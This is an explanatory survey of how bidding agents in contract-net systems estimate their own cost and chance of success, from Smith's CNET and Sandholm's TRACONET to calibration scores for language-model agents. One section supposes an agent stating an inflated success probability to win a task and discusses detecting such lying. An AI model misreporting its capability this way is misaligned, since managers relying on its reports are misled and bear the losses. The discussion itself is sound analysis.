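# How contractors judge their own capability when bidding for tasks, from classical cost estimates to language-model agents

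## What a bid tells the one who assigns the task

A contract net divides work among computer programs, robots or other agents without a central planner. An agent with a task to assign, the manager, sends out a description of it, the announcement. Agents that might do the work, the contractors, answer with bids. A bid is whatever a contractor tells the manager about itself before the manager decides. The manager compares the bids and sends its preferred contractor an award, which forms a contract between them. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) set out these terms. An agent holds a role only for a particular task, so a contractor that splits its task and announces the pieces becomes the manager of those pieces.

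The manager usually cannot look inside the contractors, so a good assignment depends on good bids. Engineers in effect wrote early contractors' bids in advance, as lists of equipment and formulas for cost. Contractors built on large language models can instead estimate how likely they are to succeed, but tests in 2025 and 2026 found that they do so poorly.

Suppose a manager maintains a software library, and a user reports that one part of it reads the date 03/04 as 3 April while another reads it as 4 March. The manager announces the repair task, and contractors A, B and C bid. The repair succeeds if the library's tests pass afterwards. A estimates a 60% chance of success and a cost of 90 cents for the attempt, B estimates 85% and 85 cents, and C estimates 80% and $1.60. Based on these numbers, the manager should choose B, which claims the best chance and the lowest cost.

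### Three questions a bid may answer

A manager needs to know whether a contractor can do the task at all. To fix the date bug, the contractor must handle the library's programming language, have permission to change the files and be able to run the tests. Smith's announcement includes an eligibility specification for such conditions and a bid specification, which lists the facts the manager wants to see in a bid. Contractors usually respond with a capability description, a list of what an agent has or can do, separate from any estimate of its success on the task in hand. For a task such as reporting a room's temperature, this is nearly all a manager needs, since any working thermometer in the room will do. It is not enough for debugging, because A, B and C all have the right tools and any of them may still fail.

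A bid estimates what the attempt will require, which may be measured in money, time or, for language models, tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that providers count to bill for use.

A contractor's chance of success is well defined only once the manager has fixed the conditions, such as how many attempts the contractor gets and whether it may run the tests and revise its work or must submit a single patch without testing it. The scaffold, the software that gives a language model tools, feedback and retries, can change that chance considerably even when the model stays the same. An advance estimate is an agent's statement, made before it attempts a task, of its chance of success or of the resources it will use. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) distinguishes it from the confidence an agent expresses in an answer it has already produced, which comes too late to guide the award.

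A manager needs to know both the cost and the chance of success. C is 20 percentage points more likely than A to repair the bug and costs 70 cents more. If the manager pays for the attempt, C is the better choice only when the repair is worth more than $3.50, because a fifth of its value must exceed the extra 70 cents. Fradkin and Krishnan give the general condition that the value of the task, multiplied by the difference in the chances of success, must exceed the difference in cost.

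Contractors sometimes combine their chance of success and their cost into one price. A contractor that pays for its own attempt and receives money only for a working repair expects to earn p × b − c, where p is its chance of success, b its price and c its cost. It therefore breaks even at b = c/p. The break-even price is $1.50 for A, $1.00 for B and $2.00 for C. A manager that sees only the $2.00 cannot tell C from a contractor that spends 20 cents and succeeds one time in ten.

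### Where the answers come from

A contractor can calculate its bid from a model of itself. Its builder might estimate the computing time by multiplying the number of files in the library by the average time per file, and estimate the chance of success from the share of earlier date bugs that the contractor repaired. Either estimate can be badly wrong if the formula omits something or the repair record is out of date, but an engineer can inspect the calculation and find the error.

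Alternatively, the contractor states a judgment about itself. In a simple example, Fradkin and Krishnan show the model the problem and the commands that will check the solution, then ask for the probability that it could complete the task correctly in one attempt and for the total number of tokens it would use. The model can give a rationale, but the number need not come from any record or formula that an engineer could inspect. If B replies "0.85", the manager has little information beyond that figure.

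Asking contractors to assess themselves is attractive because their judgment can take account of details that a formula leaves out, such as an odd remark in the bug report. But according to Fradkin and Krishnan, a self-assessment improves the assignment only if it adds to what the manager already knows. If the manager's records show that A repairs six bugs in ten, a bid of 60% from A gives the manager no new information.

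### Honest error and deliberate misreporting

Suppose B's real chance of repairing the date bug is far from the 85% it stated. B may have believed that figure, or it may have estimated 40% and stated 85% to win the task. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, truthful if it states only what is true, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. B is honest but deluded in the first case and dishonest in the second, where its private estimate may still be accurate.

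Applying the distinction to a program requires some way to infer what the program believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver take it as true. As a proxy for belief, they use the answer a model gives when it is under no pressure to deceive, provided that answer is consistent with its replies to related questions. One could test a bid the same way by asking B for the same estimate when no award depends on it. If B says 85% again, honest error is the more likely explanation, whereas a drop to 40% would suggest misreporting.

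The method has limits, since a model may have no settled estimate to find. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the general point that honesty is operationally undefined where researchers lack insight into what a model takes to be true. A manager that has only bids and outcomes is in this position, because its record of B looks the same whether B was mistaken or lying. The difference still matters, because changing the payment rule can remove a contractor's motive to misreport but cannot give it self-knowledge it lacks.

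### Calibration and discrimination

One failure does not show that a stated 85% chance of success was wrong. The manager needs a series of bids and results to check such estimates, so suppose it has kept them from ten earlier bugs for each contractor. Each contractor repaired six of its ten bugs. Contractor A stated 60% every time. B stated 95% for the six bugs it repaired and 85% for the four it failed to repair. C stated 80% for five bugs, of which it repaired four, and 40% for the other five, of which it repaired two.

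Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated contractor completes about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. C is calibrated at both of its levels. A is perfectly calibrated, but its bids are useless for deciding which bugs to send it, because they are the same for the bugs it repairs and the bugs it fails to repair. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make the general point that a forecaster that always gives the true average is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about which cases will go well. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, illustrate this with an imagined code-review agent that gives roughly 70% confidence to every bug it flags, real or spurious.

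A lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks one will solve than to tasks one will fail. B discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident, meaning that its average stated probability (91%) is higher than its actual success rate (60%). Underconfidence is the reverse. B's fault is easier to repair, because a manager with B's past record can learn to read 95% as yes and 85% as no. The manager can't correct A's probabilities this way, because they don't separate the tasks A will solve from those it will fail.

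The file also changes the award for the date bug. B won with the most attractive bid, 85%, but it has failed all four times it bid that figure. C bid 80%, and it has repaired four in five of the bugs on which it made that bid. Ten bugs are a thin record, but the record so far favours C.

### The usual scores

Researchers condense such files into a few numbers. For the three contractors they are:

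| Contractor | Brier score | Brier skill | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B: 95% or 85% | 0.29 | −0.21 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| C: 80% or 40% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.71 |

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Contractor A is off by 0.4 on six bugs and by 0.6 on four, so its score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a contractor gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If B believed its chance was 40%, it would expect a score of 0.24 for saying so and about 0.44 for claiming 85%. A contractor gains from exaggerating only when something besides the score, such as winning the task, depends on the probability it states.

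A raw Brier score is hard to interpret because it depends on how often the contractor succeeds. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that a forecaster that always states the base rate p, the overall share of successes, scores p(1 − p). For p = 0.6 this is 0.24, which is A's score. Brier skill measures improvement over that forecaster as one minus the ratio of the contractor's score to the forecaster's. A's skill is zero by construction. C's is positive because its bids carry a little information about individual bugs.

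B has negative skill even though it separates its successes from its failures without a mistake. A decomposition that Lin and colleagues attribute to Murphy (1973) explains why. The Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term fixed by the base rate. For B, the penalty is 0.29 and the credit is 0.24, the largest possible at this base rate. For C, the penalty is zero and the credit is 0.04. B's estimates separate easy bugs from hard ones far better than C's do, but they are so inflated that the penalty exceeds the credit.

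Expected calibration error measures only calibration. To compute it, one sorts the bids into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the share of successes in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of tasks. With ten equal bins, B's two levels fall into separate bins and the error is 0.37. With five bins, they share a bin and the error drops to 0.31 for the same bids. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which of two methods looks better. Rabanser and colleagues subtract this error and the Brier score each from one, so higher is better in their figures.

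AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the share of bets you would win if you repeatedly drew one success and one failure at random and bet that the success had the higher probability. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The formula in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) counts a tie as half a win, which makes a real difference for contractors that state round numbers. C's six successes and four failures form 24 pairs, with 12 wins, 10 ties and 2 losses, so its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Without credit for ties, it would be 0.50.

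A high AUROC is of limited use to a manager because it only compares a contractor's bids with one another. To assign a single bug, the manager must compare bids from different contractors. Calibration therefore also matters, because the same bid has to mean the same thing from every contractor.

### Reserve prices and second-price auctions

Some managers award tasks by auction. The manager rejects any bid above the reserve price, which is the most it will pay. In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest price. At the break-even prices for the date bug, B wins with a bid of $1.00 and receives A's price of $1.50 if the repair works. B's bid affects whether it wins but not what it receives. Asking more than its break-even price could only lose B work worth having, and asking less could only win it work at a loss, so B has no reason to misreport. The rule can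 work even with a single bidder. Fradkin and Krishnan draw the reserve price at random, independently of the bid, and use it in place of the second-lowest price.

All of this concerns B's motives. If B sincerely believes its chance of success is 85% but the true chance is 20%, its real break-even price is $4.25, and at a price of $1.50 it loses an average of 55 cents per attempt.

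## 1980 to 1993: from describing equipment to computing marginal cost

Contractor B lost money because it sincerely overestimated itself. The first contractors could hardly make that mistake, since their bids seldom contained any estimate. Smith developed the contract net on CNET, a simulator of a network of processors solving one problem together. His main example was a network of sensors and computers that covers a large area and keeps a map of the vehicles moving through it. A contractor in this network bids by listing its equipment and position. By 1993, contractors in a system for delivery companies were bidding costs they computed from their own routes.

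### The signal task

Before the network can map traffic, it has to connect its sensors to its computers. Some nodes (Smith's word for the machines in the network) have plenty of processing power but no sensors. They act as managers for the signal task, which is to collect raw sensor data and extract features from it. Each manager needs sensor nodes that cover its surroundings with a suitable variety of sensors. The sensor nodes have little processing power, and the best manager for each is the nearest one, because distance can cause communication problems.

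Smith prints a sample of each message. The announcement comes from node 25 and gives the type of task, SIGNAL, and the node's own position. Its eligibility specification reads MUST-HAVE SENSOR and MUST-HAVE POSITION AREA A, so a node without a sensor or outside area A does not bid. The announcement ends with a bid specification, which requires the bidder's latitude and longitude and the name and type of each of its sensors, and a deadline.

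An eligible sensor node ranks the signal announcements it receives by the distance to each manager and waits in case a closer manager sends one. Just before the nearest manager's deadline, it sends that manager a bid. The sample bid, from node 42, gives the node's position and lists three sensors: S1 and S2, which are of type S, and T1, which is of type T. The manager, node 25, compares the bids, chooses a set of nodes that covers its area, and sends the awards. Its award to node 42 specifies S1 and S2, so node 42 is to supply data from those two sensors but not from T1.

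Node 42's bid contains no price, probability of success, or comparison with other nodes. The manager compares the nodes, using a procedure that the system's designer wrote for ranking bids on signal tasks.

Bids can contain even less. Smith (1980), in *Applications of the Contract Net Framework*, used the protocol to place N queens on an N × N chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. A node that receives a partly filled board adds a queen to the next column in every permitted way and announces each resulting board as a new task. Smith left the bid specification empty on the grounds that any processor with the procedure for extending a board can do the task. If all nodes have this procedure, a bid means only that the sender is willing, and the first bidder wins. A contractor may still report failure, but only when the board it received has no solution, so every other contractor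 would have reported the same.

One early example does ask for an estimate. In *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, a 1981 memo by Davis and Smith, a node announces a task to compute a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Bidders must have a device named FFTBOX and state their estimated time to completion. The protocol could therefore carry estimates from the start, but the memo leaves it to the user to decide how a node should arrive at one. For this task a designer could write a reasonable formula, because the announcement gives the number of data points (1,024) and the standard algorithm takes the same number of steps for any signal of that length.

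### What made the descriptions reliable

Davis and Smith modelled the contract net on a group of human experts sharing a large job. An expert who meets a task outside his field describes it to the group, and a colleague who believes he can do it volunteers, perhaps mentioning relevant skills. The protocol kept the volunteering and the list of skills but replaced the colleague's belief with a yes-or-no check. To decide whether it is eligible for the signal task, node 42 checks its stored description for a sensor and a position in area A.

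The memo assumes that every node has a fixed position, recorded only at that node. A node includes this position in its bid to a manager that needs it. Node 42 can report its position correctly without knowing how well it performs.

The terms in the bids also have fixed meanings. Nodes exchange information in what Smith calls a common internode language, in which a statement consists of an object, an attribute and a value (for example, sensor S1, type, S). CNET supplies general terms such as TASK and TYPE, and the user adds terms for the application, such as SENSOR. The bid specification also prescribes what to report, so the manager can compare bids line by line. Unlike "type S", a stated 80% can mean different things in different bids, as the records of B and C showed.

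For each type of task, the user writes a template of procedures for steps such as ranking announcements, bidding, ranking bids and doing the work. CNET fills in many of the steps the user leaves out. If the user gives no procedure for ranking bids, for instance, the manager prefers the bidder that needs the least additional information. A node that lacks the program for the fast Fourier transform can put the line REQUIRE PROCEDURE NAME FFT in its bid, and the manager can send the program with the award. A node can get a missing procedure this way but not a missing sensor, because the manager can send only what fits in a message.

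The nodes also had no reason to exaggerate. Davis and Smith describe a system designed from scratch for a single purpose, with nodes that are "perfectly willing to accommodate one another". A node earns nothing from an award, and the same designer wrote both its bidding procedures and the manager's procedures.

Under these conditions, a manager can trust a bid to describe a node's equipment, but the description doesn't guarantee usable data. Node 42 can truthfully list a sensor of type S even if that sensor, S1, has drifted out of adjustment. In the contract net, the engineer who writes the eligibility specification and the procedure for ranking bids must judge whether a node with a type S sensor in area A will deliver usable data. If the engineer is wrong, the error applies to every node of that description, and the bids will contain no sign of it.

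Bidding among computers predates Smith, who cites the Distributed Computing System (DCS), which Farber and colleagues described in 1972 and 1973. A request for bids in DCS gave the name of a process and the amount of memory it needed, and each bid was a measure of the bidder's free memory. A machine can read that number directly, and managers can compare bids without any special procedure. Smith objected that free memory is only one factor in whether a node suits a task. Node 25, for example, needed sensors of particular types in particular places, so comparing free memory would not have helped it. The contract net allowed richer descriptions, but somebody had to decide which facts mattered for each kind of task.

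### Declining, queueing and trying again

If a manager receives no bids, it cannot tell whether all the suitable nodes are busy, an idle node has ranked other tasks higher, or no node can do the task. Smith therefore allows a manager to demand an immediate response. Each node must then reply at once with an ordinary bid or one of three standard answers: BUSY (eligible but occupied), LOW RANKING (other tasks come first), or INELIGIBLE (fails the specification). If every node is busy or ranks the task low, the manager can wait and announce the task again. If every node is ineligible, repeating the announcement is pointless, but the manager can loosen the specification.

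A manager that has a suitable node in mind can skip the announcement and send that node an award directly. Because the node has not bid for the task, it may refuse, giving a reason such as INELIGIBLE or NO TEMPLATE, which means that it lacks the procedures for that type of task. A node that is eligible and has the procedures still applies the designer's criteria for accepting such awards. None of these standard answers lets a node indicate that it could attempt the task but would probably fail. Eligibility is either yes or no, and a low ranking only compares the task with others on offer.

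A node that has bid must accept the award. DCS had allowed nodes to refuse awards, but Smith decided against this because every award would then require at least one more message, and many more if several bidders refused in turn. Only idle nodes may bid in CNET, and they may submit at most one bid at each opportunity, which makes it less likely that a node bids for far more work than it can handle. But a node that is still idle while its first bid is undecided may bid again and win both tasks. It then queues the contracts and works through them in order of arrival, so the second task may have to wait while another suitable node is idle. Smith accepted some imbalance in the workload to save messages, though he called these choices tentative.

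The network can also recover when a contractor breaks down. Every contract links a contractor to its manager, so the manager can detect the failure, announce the task again and award it to another node. This takes time, but nobody needs to have predicted the failure. Smith's sample bids contain no record of earlier failures, and the default procedure for ranking bids doesn't use one, so a node that has just failed can compete for the next task on the same terms as before.

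When the network is so busy that most task announcements go unanswered, the procedure can run in reverse. A node that becomes idle broadcasts its capabilities and the conditions it looks for in a task, and a manager with a matching task sends it an award directly. The node can describe itself before seeing the task because its position and sensors do not depend on the task, whereas its chance of success would.

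### The missing bid

CNET has no default for the template procedure that decides whether to bid. The contract net thus specified how bids were sent and what form they took, but left their content to the user. This is a large gap for an application with prices. Vidal notes in a lecture slide from *Contract Net Task Allocation* that the standard protocol does not say how much an agent should bid, and suggests marginal cost as a simple option, reasoning that competition will eventually push bids to that level anyway.

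*An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations* (Sandholm, 1993) supplied the missing method for computing bids and awards. Sandholm tested it in TRACONET, a system in which the dispatch centres of different companies trade deliveries. Each centre is responsible for the deliveries from certain factories and has its own vehicles, which differ in cost per kilometre, weight and volume capacity, and maximum driving time and distance. Since the centres' territories overlap, another centre can often handle a delivery more cheaply than the one responsible for it.

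Each centre first plans routes for its own deliveries. It then offers some of these deliveries to other centres and announces the highest price it will pay. Each of the other centres computes what a delivery would cost it, and bids that amount if it is below the maximum. The first centre awards the delivery to the lowest bidder, but may reject every bid.

The computation uses a function f that gives the total cost of the best routes for a set of deliveries. If T_cur is the set of deliveries a centre already has and T is the set on offer, then the marginal cost of taking on T is

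c_add(T) = f(T_cur ∪ T) − f(T_cur),

where T_cur ∪ T means the two sets together. The manager computes its saving from giving T away in the same manner:

c_rem(T) = f(T_cur) − f(T_cur − T).

Suppose the contractor's routes cost 100 now and would cost 112 with the new delivery. Its marginal cost is 12, so it bids 12. The manager would save 20 by removing the delivery from its own routes, so it announces a maximum price of 20. In Sandholm's experiments the price was halfway between the maximum and the bid, which here is 16. The manager pays 16 to save 20, the contractor receives 16 for work that costs 12, and each gains 4. Together the two companies spend 8 less on transport, and the price affects only how they share that saving.

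A centre can thus bid sensibly without knowing the other centres' vehicles, routes or costs. The same delivery may add 12 to one centre's costs and 40 to another's because the first already has a truck passing nearby. A list of equipment would not show this difference, since both centres may own the same kinds of truck.

The marginal cost of a set of deliveries can differ from the sum of their individual marginal costs. Suppose a manager sends a truck to a distant town with two deliveries. Removing one saves almost nothing, because the truck still has to make the trip for the other, but removing both saves the whole trip. If the manager announces them one at a time, it may find no contractor for either, even though another centre would take the pair. TRACONET's more elaborate versions therefore bundled certain deliveries, such as those with neighbouring stops on a route. Contractors could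 bid only on the bundles as announced.

Unlike Smith's nodes, the centres in TRACONET could belong to competing companies, and the halfway price gives a company some reason to overstate its cost. If the contractor in the example bids 18 instead of 12 and still wins, the price rises to 19 and its gain rises from 4 to 7. In Sandholm's experiments the contractors bid the cost they computed, so the errors in their bids were unintentional.

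### When other bids are pending

The bid of 12 was right for the routes the contractor had when it calculated the bid. Like Smith, Sandholm allowed a contractor to have several bids undecided at once to speed up negotiations. But a delivery centre's marginal costs change as it wins awards, unlike a node's sensors in the signal task.

Call the new delivery X, and suppose the contractor has already bid for two others. Y goes to an address next door to X. Z is bulky and fits in the truck with Y but not with X, so that taking both X and Z requires an additional trip. What X costs then depends on which of the pending bids succeed:

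| Pending bids that succeed | Routes without X | Routes with X | Marginal cost of X | Gain if the contractor bid 12 | Gain if it bid 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 100 | 112 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Y | 115 | 119 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Z | 125 | 155 | 30 | −14 | −18 |
| Y and Z | 140 | 162 | 22 | −6 | −10 |

The last two columns use the halfway price, which is 16 after a bid of 12 and 12 after a bid of 4.

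Sandholm sets the lower limit for a bid at the smallest marginal cost over all combinations of pending bids that could still succeed, and the upper limit at the largest. Bidding the lower limit is opportunistic pricing, and bidding the upper limit is safe pricing. Here the opportunistic bid is 4 and the safe one would be 30. A safe contractor cannot lose on X, but it does not bid because 30 is above the manager's maximum of 20. If it then wins neither Y nor Z, the two companies have missed a trade that would have saved them 8. The opportunistic contractor makes the trade, but gains only if it wins Y and not Z.

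Two other prices lie between the limits. The price is 22 if the contractor assumes that all its pending bids will succeed, and 12 if it assumes that none will. TRACONET used the second assumption, which Sandholm calls semi-opportunistic and says is faster to compute. It is also more accurate when few bids succeed, as is usual in a network with many agents.

In the example, if Y and Z each have a one in ten chance of success, independently of each other, the average marginal cost of X is 13.0, and a bid of 12 is nearly right. If each has an even chance, the average is 17, and a contractor that bids 12 and receives 16 will lose 1 on average, even though it calculated the cost for its current routes correctly. None of Sandholm's four prices uses such probabilities, so a centre could not adjust its bid to how often it had won before.

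Before bidding, a centre in TRACONET also checks that it could handle all its deliveries if it won this bid and every pending bid that could still succeed. The check again gives only a yes or no, so the centre cannot report that it would probably manage. Neither its bid nor the manager's award accounts for the chance that the delivery might fail.

The amount a manager saves by giving away a task can also change. A manager might give away its only delivery to a distant town to save the trip, then win a pending bid for another delivery there and have to send the truck anyway. Just before sending an award, a TRACONET manager checks that its saving exceeds the bid, but this calculation also assumes that none of the manager's own pending bids will succeed.

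### Approximate routes and unprofitable awards

The formulas assume that a centre can find the best routes for any set of deliveries. Finding them takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and the limits for opportunistic and safe pricing require many such calculations. Ten compatible pending bids, for example, give 1,024 combinations. The centres therefore used a heuristic, a quick method that finds good routes but not necessarily the best ones. They priced a new delivery by inserting it into the existing routes without rearranging them.

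The centre's bid is the difference between two route costs, with and without the new delivery. The heuristic may find routes that cost more than the best ones in either case, so the bid may be too low or too high. Suppose again that the best routes cost 100 without the delivery and 112 with it. If the heuristic finds routes for 106 and inserts the delivery for another 9, the total is 115, and the centre bids 9 when the true marginal cost is 12. If inserting the delivery costs another 17 instead, the centre bids 17. In both cases the centre has correctly computed what the delivery adds to its current routes, but it would get a different figure if it planned better. Sandholm requires a centre to leave the negotiations before it replans its routes from scratch, because that would invalidate the marginal costs it computed earlier.

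An error in the manager's announcement is less serious. If the announced maximum is too low, some centres do not bid even though both sides would have profited from their taking the delivery. If it is too high, the manager receives bids not worth accepting, but it can reject them because an announcement does not commit it. A bid, as in Smith's protocol, commits the contractor until the manager sends the award or a message that the bid has lost.

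This commitment turns a wrong bid into a loss. In the table, a contractor that bids 12 for X and then wins Z must still deliver X for 16, at a cost of 30. The companies also lose overall, because the manager saves only 20. The trade was meant to reduce the cost of handling X, but it moved X to a centre where that cost is higher.

Sandholm argued against non-binding bids, which would let contractors back out. The contractor would have to confirm each award, and the manager would have to keep the delivery in its own routes until then. If those routes changed in the meantime, the manager's calculation would be out of date instead of the contractor's. Later protocols did let contractors back out, in exchange for a penalty.

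### The test with five Finnish centres

Sandholm tested the system on a week of real vehicle and delivery data from five dispatch centres around Finland, three owned by one company and two by another. Each centre had its own workstation and started from routes that a heuristic had built. In half an hour, the centres went through 100 to 200 cycles of reading announcements, bidding, making and receiving awards, and announcing deliveries of their own.

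Sandholm reports that trading cut transport costs considerably in a reasonable time. The centres started from routes they had planned separately, so the test shows that trading improved on separate planning, but not how close the result came to the best plan for all five. It also provides little evidence about companies that plan in different ways, because the centres all used similar routing programs.

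A comparison of two versions of the system is more informative about the quality of the bids. In the first, a centre could have many announcements and bids pending at once. Its costs did not fall steadily, because it occasionally had to take a delivery that had become unprofitable since it bid. Other trades made up for some of these losses within the period shown. In the second version, each centre could have only one of each pending, and every centre's costs fell steadily.

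The first version reduced costs more per cycle, but each cycle involved more messages and Sandholm gave the centres longer time limits, so they completed fewer cycles in the same time. Its advantage per minute must therefore have been smaller than its advantage per cycle.

The second version still did not guarantee that costs would never rise, because a manager could give away a delivery while its own bid was pending. Under opportunistic pricing, centres could have prevented this only by holding back awards until they had no bids outstanding, which would have taken even more cycles. Safe pricing offers the same guarantee, but Sandholm's centres did not use it because the upper limit takes longer to compute.

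### Finding the source of an error

Suppose a centre finds it was paid 16 for a delivery that cost it 30. If it kept a list of the deliveries and pending bids it had when it bid, an engineer can repeat the calculation. With that list, the program again returns 12, the centre's bid. When the engineer adds delivery Z, which the centre won later, the program returns 30. The difference of 18 comes entirely from assuming that no pending bid would succeed. The centre could avoid such losses by using safe pricing or by making one bid at a time.

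If the program had returned 12 even with Z on the list, the engineer would look for another cause. The engineer could run a slower, more thorough routing program to check whether the heuristic had missed better routes. If it found none, some of the data might be wrong, such as a vehicle's cost per kilometre.

The engineer can check a signal-task bid in a similar way. If node 42 sends no usable data, the engineer can check the node's record for sensor S1 and test whether the sensor works. If the node has the sensor and it works, the designer may have been wrong to assume that sensors of type S are good enough for the task.

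TRACONET depends on a cost function that someone can write down. Sandholm says the method applies to other kinds of task if each agent has a reasonable cost function. A delivery centre has one because roads, vehicles and loads determine most of its costs. The function will still leave things out, such as a truck breaking down on the way. If the calculated cost of a delivery is 12 whatever other deliveries the centre could have had, and the actual cost was 20, the engineer can at least infer from the difference of 8 that the function is missing something.

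## 1995 to 2009: contractors unsure of their own cost or success

An engineer who finds an omission in the cost function can correct later bids, but a contractor already bound by a contract must still make the delivery at a loss. From 1995, Sandholm and others studied contractors that know their cost estimates may be wrong when they bid. Their proposals let a contractor back out for a fee, pay for a better estimate, or learn from earlier results how to adjust its bids. Other researchers worked out how to pay contractors that might not finish the task.

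### Backing out for a fee

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) analyses contracts that either party may leave by paying the other a set penalty. The size of the penalty determines the level of commitment, which ranges from none, when leaving is free, to that of an award in TRACONET, when the penalty is high enough that nobody leaves.

The contractor in the earlier example agreed to make a delivery for 16, but the cost of making it rose to 30 when the contractor won another. If the contractor can withdraw for a penalty of 5, it loses 5 instead of 14. The manager then has to make the delivery itself at a cost of 20, but the penalty reduces its net cost to 15, which is less than the 16 it would have paid the contractor.

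A contractor in this position should withdraw when its cost exceeds the price plus the penalty, here 21. A penalty of 4 would work slightly better, because the contractor would then withdraw whenever its cost exceeded 20, which is exactly when the manager can make the delivery more cheaply. With a penalty of 14, the contractor would go ahead at any cost up to 30, and the two companies together could waste up to 10.

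Sandholm and Lesser state the rule in terms of outside offers, meaning what each party could get from somebody else. This is nearly the same as stating it in terms of costs, since a truck that could earn 30 elsewhere costs its owner 30 to use here. They add that a contract's value may also change because equipment fails or a more careful calculation gives a different figure.

The rule changes if the manager may withdraw too. A contractor that wants to leave may then do better to wait, because if the manager leaves, the contractor is free without paying anything and collects the manager's penalty. Suppose the contractor has to decide first. Let P be the price, b the contractor's penalty, a the manager's penalty and q the chance that the manager will leave. A contractor with an outside offer of x gets x − b by leaving. If it stays, it gets x + a when the manager leaves and P when the manager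 does not. It should therefore leave only if x − b is greater than q(x + a) + (1 − q)P, which means

x > P + (b + qa)/(1 − q).

In Sandholm and Lesser's example, the price is 52.5 and the penalties for leaving the contract are 20 for the contractor and 30 for the manager. The manager will find another contractor at a price equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. It leaves if that price is below 22.5, so its chance of leaving is 0.225. The contractor's outside offer may lie anywhere between 0 and 110. Any offer above 72.5 would more than cover the contractor's penalty, but under the formula it leaves only for an offer above 87.0. With an offer of 80, the contractor does better to stay, because the manager may pay to leave.

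Both sides gain from this contract despite the waiting. Without it, the manager expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the contractor expects to earn 55 elsewhere, so no binding price suits both. The contract lowers the manager's expected cost to about 45.8 and raises the contractor's expected earnings to about 61.7. The gains come from cases where one of them finds a much better alternative and takes it.

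A contract could instead list the events that release a contractor, such as a breakdown or a second award. Sandholm and Lesser object that the parties may not foresee every event, that the combinations of events soon become too many to manage, and that a party may lie about an event only it can observe. The last objection is serious when a contractor has miscalculated, because nobody else sees its revised calculation. A penalty avoids this problem because the contractor pays it whatever its reason for leaving, so nobody has to verify the reason.

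The right to withdraw also reduces the work that goes into a bid. A contractor can bid using a rough estimate, calculate carefully only if it wins, and withdraw if the better figure shows a loss. It can also skip TRACONET's check that it could handle all its pending bids at once. Smith's original protocol already let a manager cancel a contract without compensation, even after the contractor had done part of the work. This was not a problem for his cooperative nodes, but a company would object to it.

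The figures above assume that both parties know how likely different outside offers are. Sandholm and Lesser also give an example in which the contractor is wrong about this. It gives up an alternative worth 55 to accept a contract at 60, which the manager can leave by paying a penalty of 10. The contractor believes that the manager's outside price will lie between 50 and 150, in which case the manager would never leave. The price actually lies between 0 and 100, so the manager leaves half the time, and the contractor then receives only the penalty. It expected 60 but earns 35 on average.

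The manager, whose beliefs are correct, gets what it expected. Sandholm and Lesser prove that this holds generally when only one party's outside offer is uncertain, so the party with the mistaken beliefs bears the loss. When both offers are uncertain, one party's mistake can affect the other's earnings, because the mistake changes when that party leaves the contract.

A contractor can benefit from withdrawing only if it discovers its error in time. If its careful calculation repeats the mistake in its rough estimate, it sees no reason to withdraw. A contractor that misjudges its chance of repairing the date bug may find out only when the tests fail, after it has already spent the effort.

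### Paying for a better estimate

A contractor that cannot withdraw must calculate carefully before it bids, and that effort is wasted if it loses. In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, Larson and Sandholm therefore treat calculation as part of the bidding strategy. Their bidders can compute for as long as they like, but each step costs money.

Suppose a manager offers a courier 16 for a delivery, and a rough estimate suggests that the delivery is equally likely to cost the courier 8 or 20. If the courier accepts without further calculation, it gains 2 on average. If it calculates the cost first, it accepts only when the cost is 8 and gains 4 on average, before paying for the calculation. The calculation is worth doing if it costs less than 2.

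In this example, the courier calculates what the delivery will cost, but calculating doesn't reduce that cost. If the courier instead searches for a better route, each improvement makes the delivery cheaper, so the courier can lower its bid. Either way, it has to judge beforehand what more computing is likely to yield.

Larson and Sandholm give each bidder a performance profile to help it decide whether to keep computing. The profile is a tree in which each branch leads to a possible result of further computing and carries the probability of that result. The bidder's earlier results determine its place in the tree and so affect whether it should continue. For example, a courier whose last few steps of computing found no better route may have reached a part of the tree where improvement is unlikely, in which case it should stop.

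In Larson and Sandholm's model, a bidder can also pay to estimate a rival's cost, because all bidders have the same algorithms and know each other's performance profiles. Suppose a courier would pay 3 to calculate its own cost and 1 to check a rival, and there is a 50% chance that the rival is unbeatable because its truck passes the address anyway. If the courier checks the rival first, it spends 2.5 on average instead of 3, because half the time it can drop out without calculating its own cost. Larson and Sandholm consider estimating rivals' costs the least desirable use of computing, because it leaves bidders with fewer resources for their own problems.

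Second-price auctions also lose one advantage when contractors must pay for estimates. A contractor that knows its break-even price should bid that price whatever its rivals do. If it has to pay to find that price, its best strategy depends on its rivals, because it shouldn't buy an estimate for an auction it is bound to lose.

Larson and Sandholm prove that bidders may pay to compute each other's valuations even in an English auction, where bids are open and successive and bidders can learn about their rivals by watching them. This does not happen if at most one bidder is uncertain about what its computing will yield. A bidder that can predict the result of its computing exactly does not compute at all until it has won.

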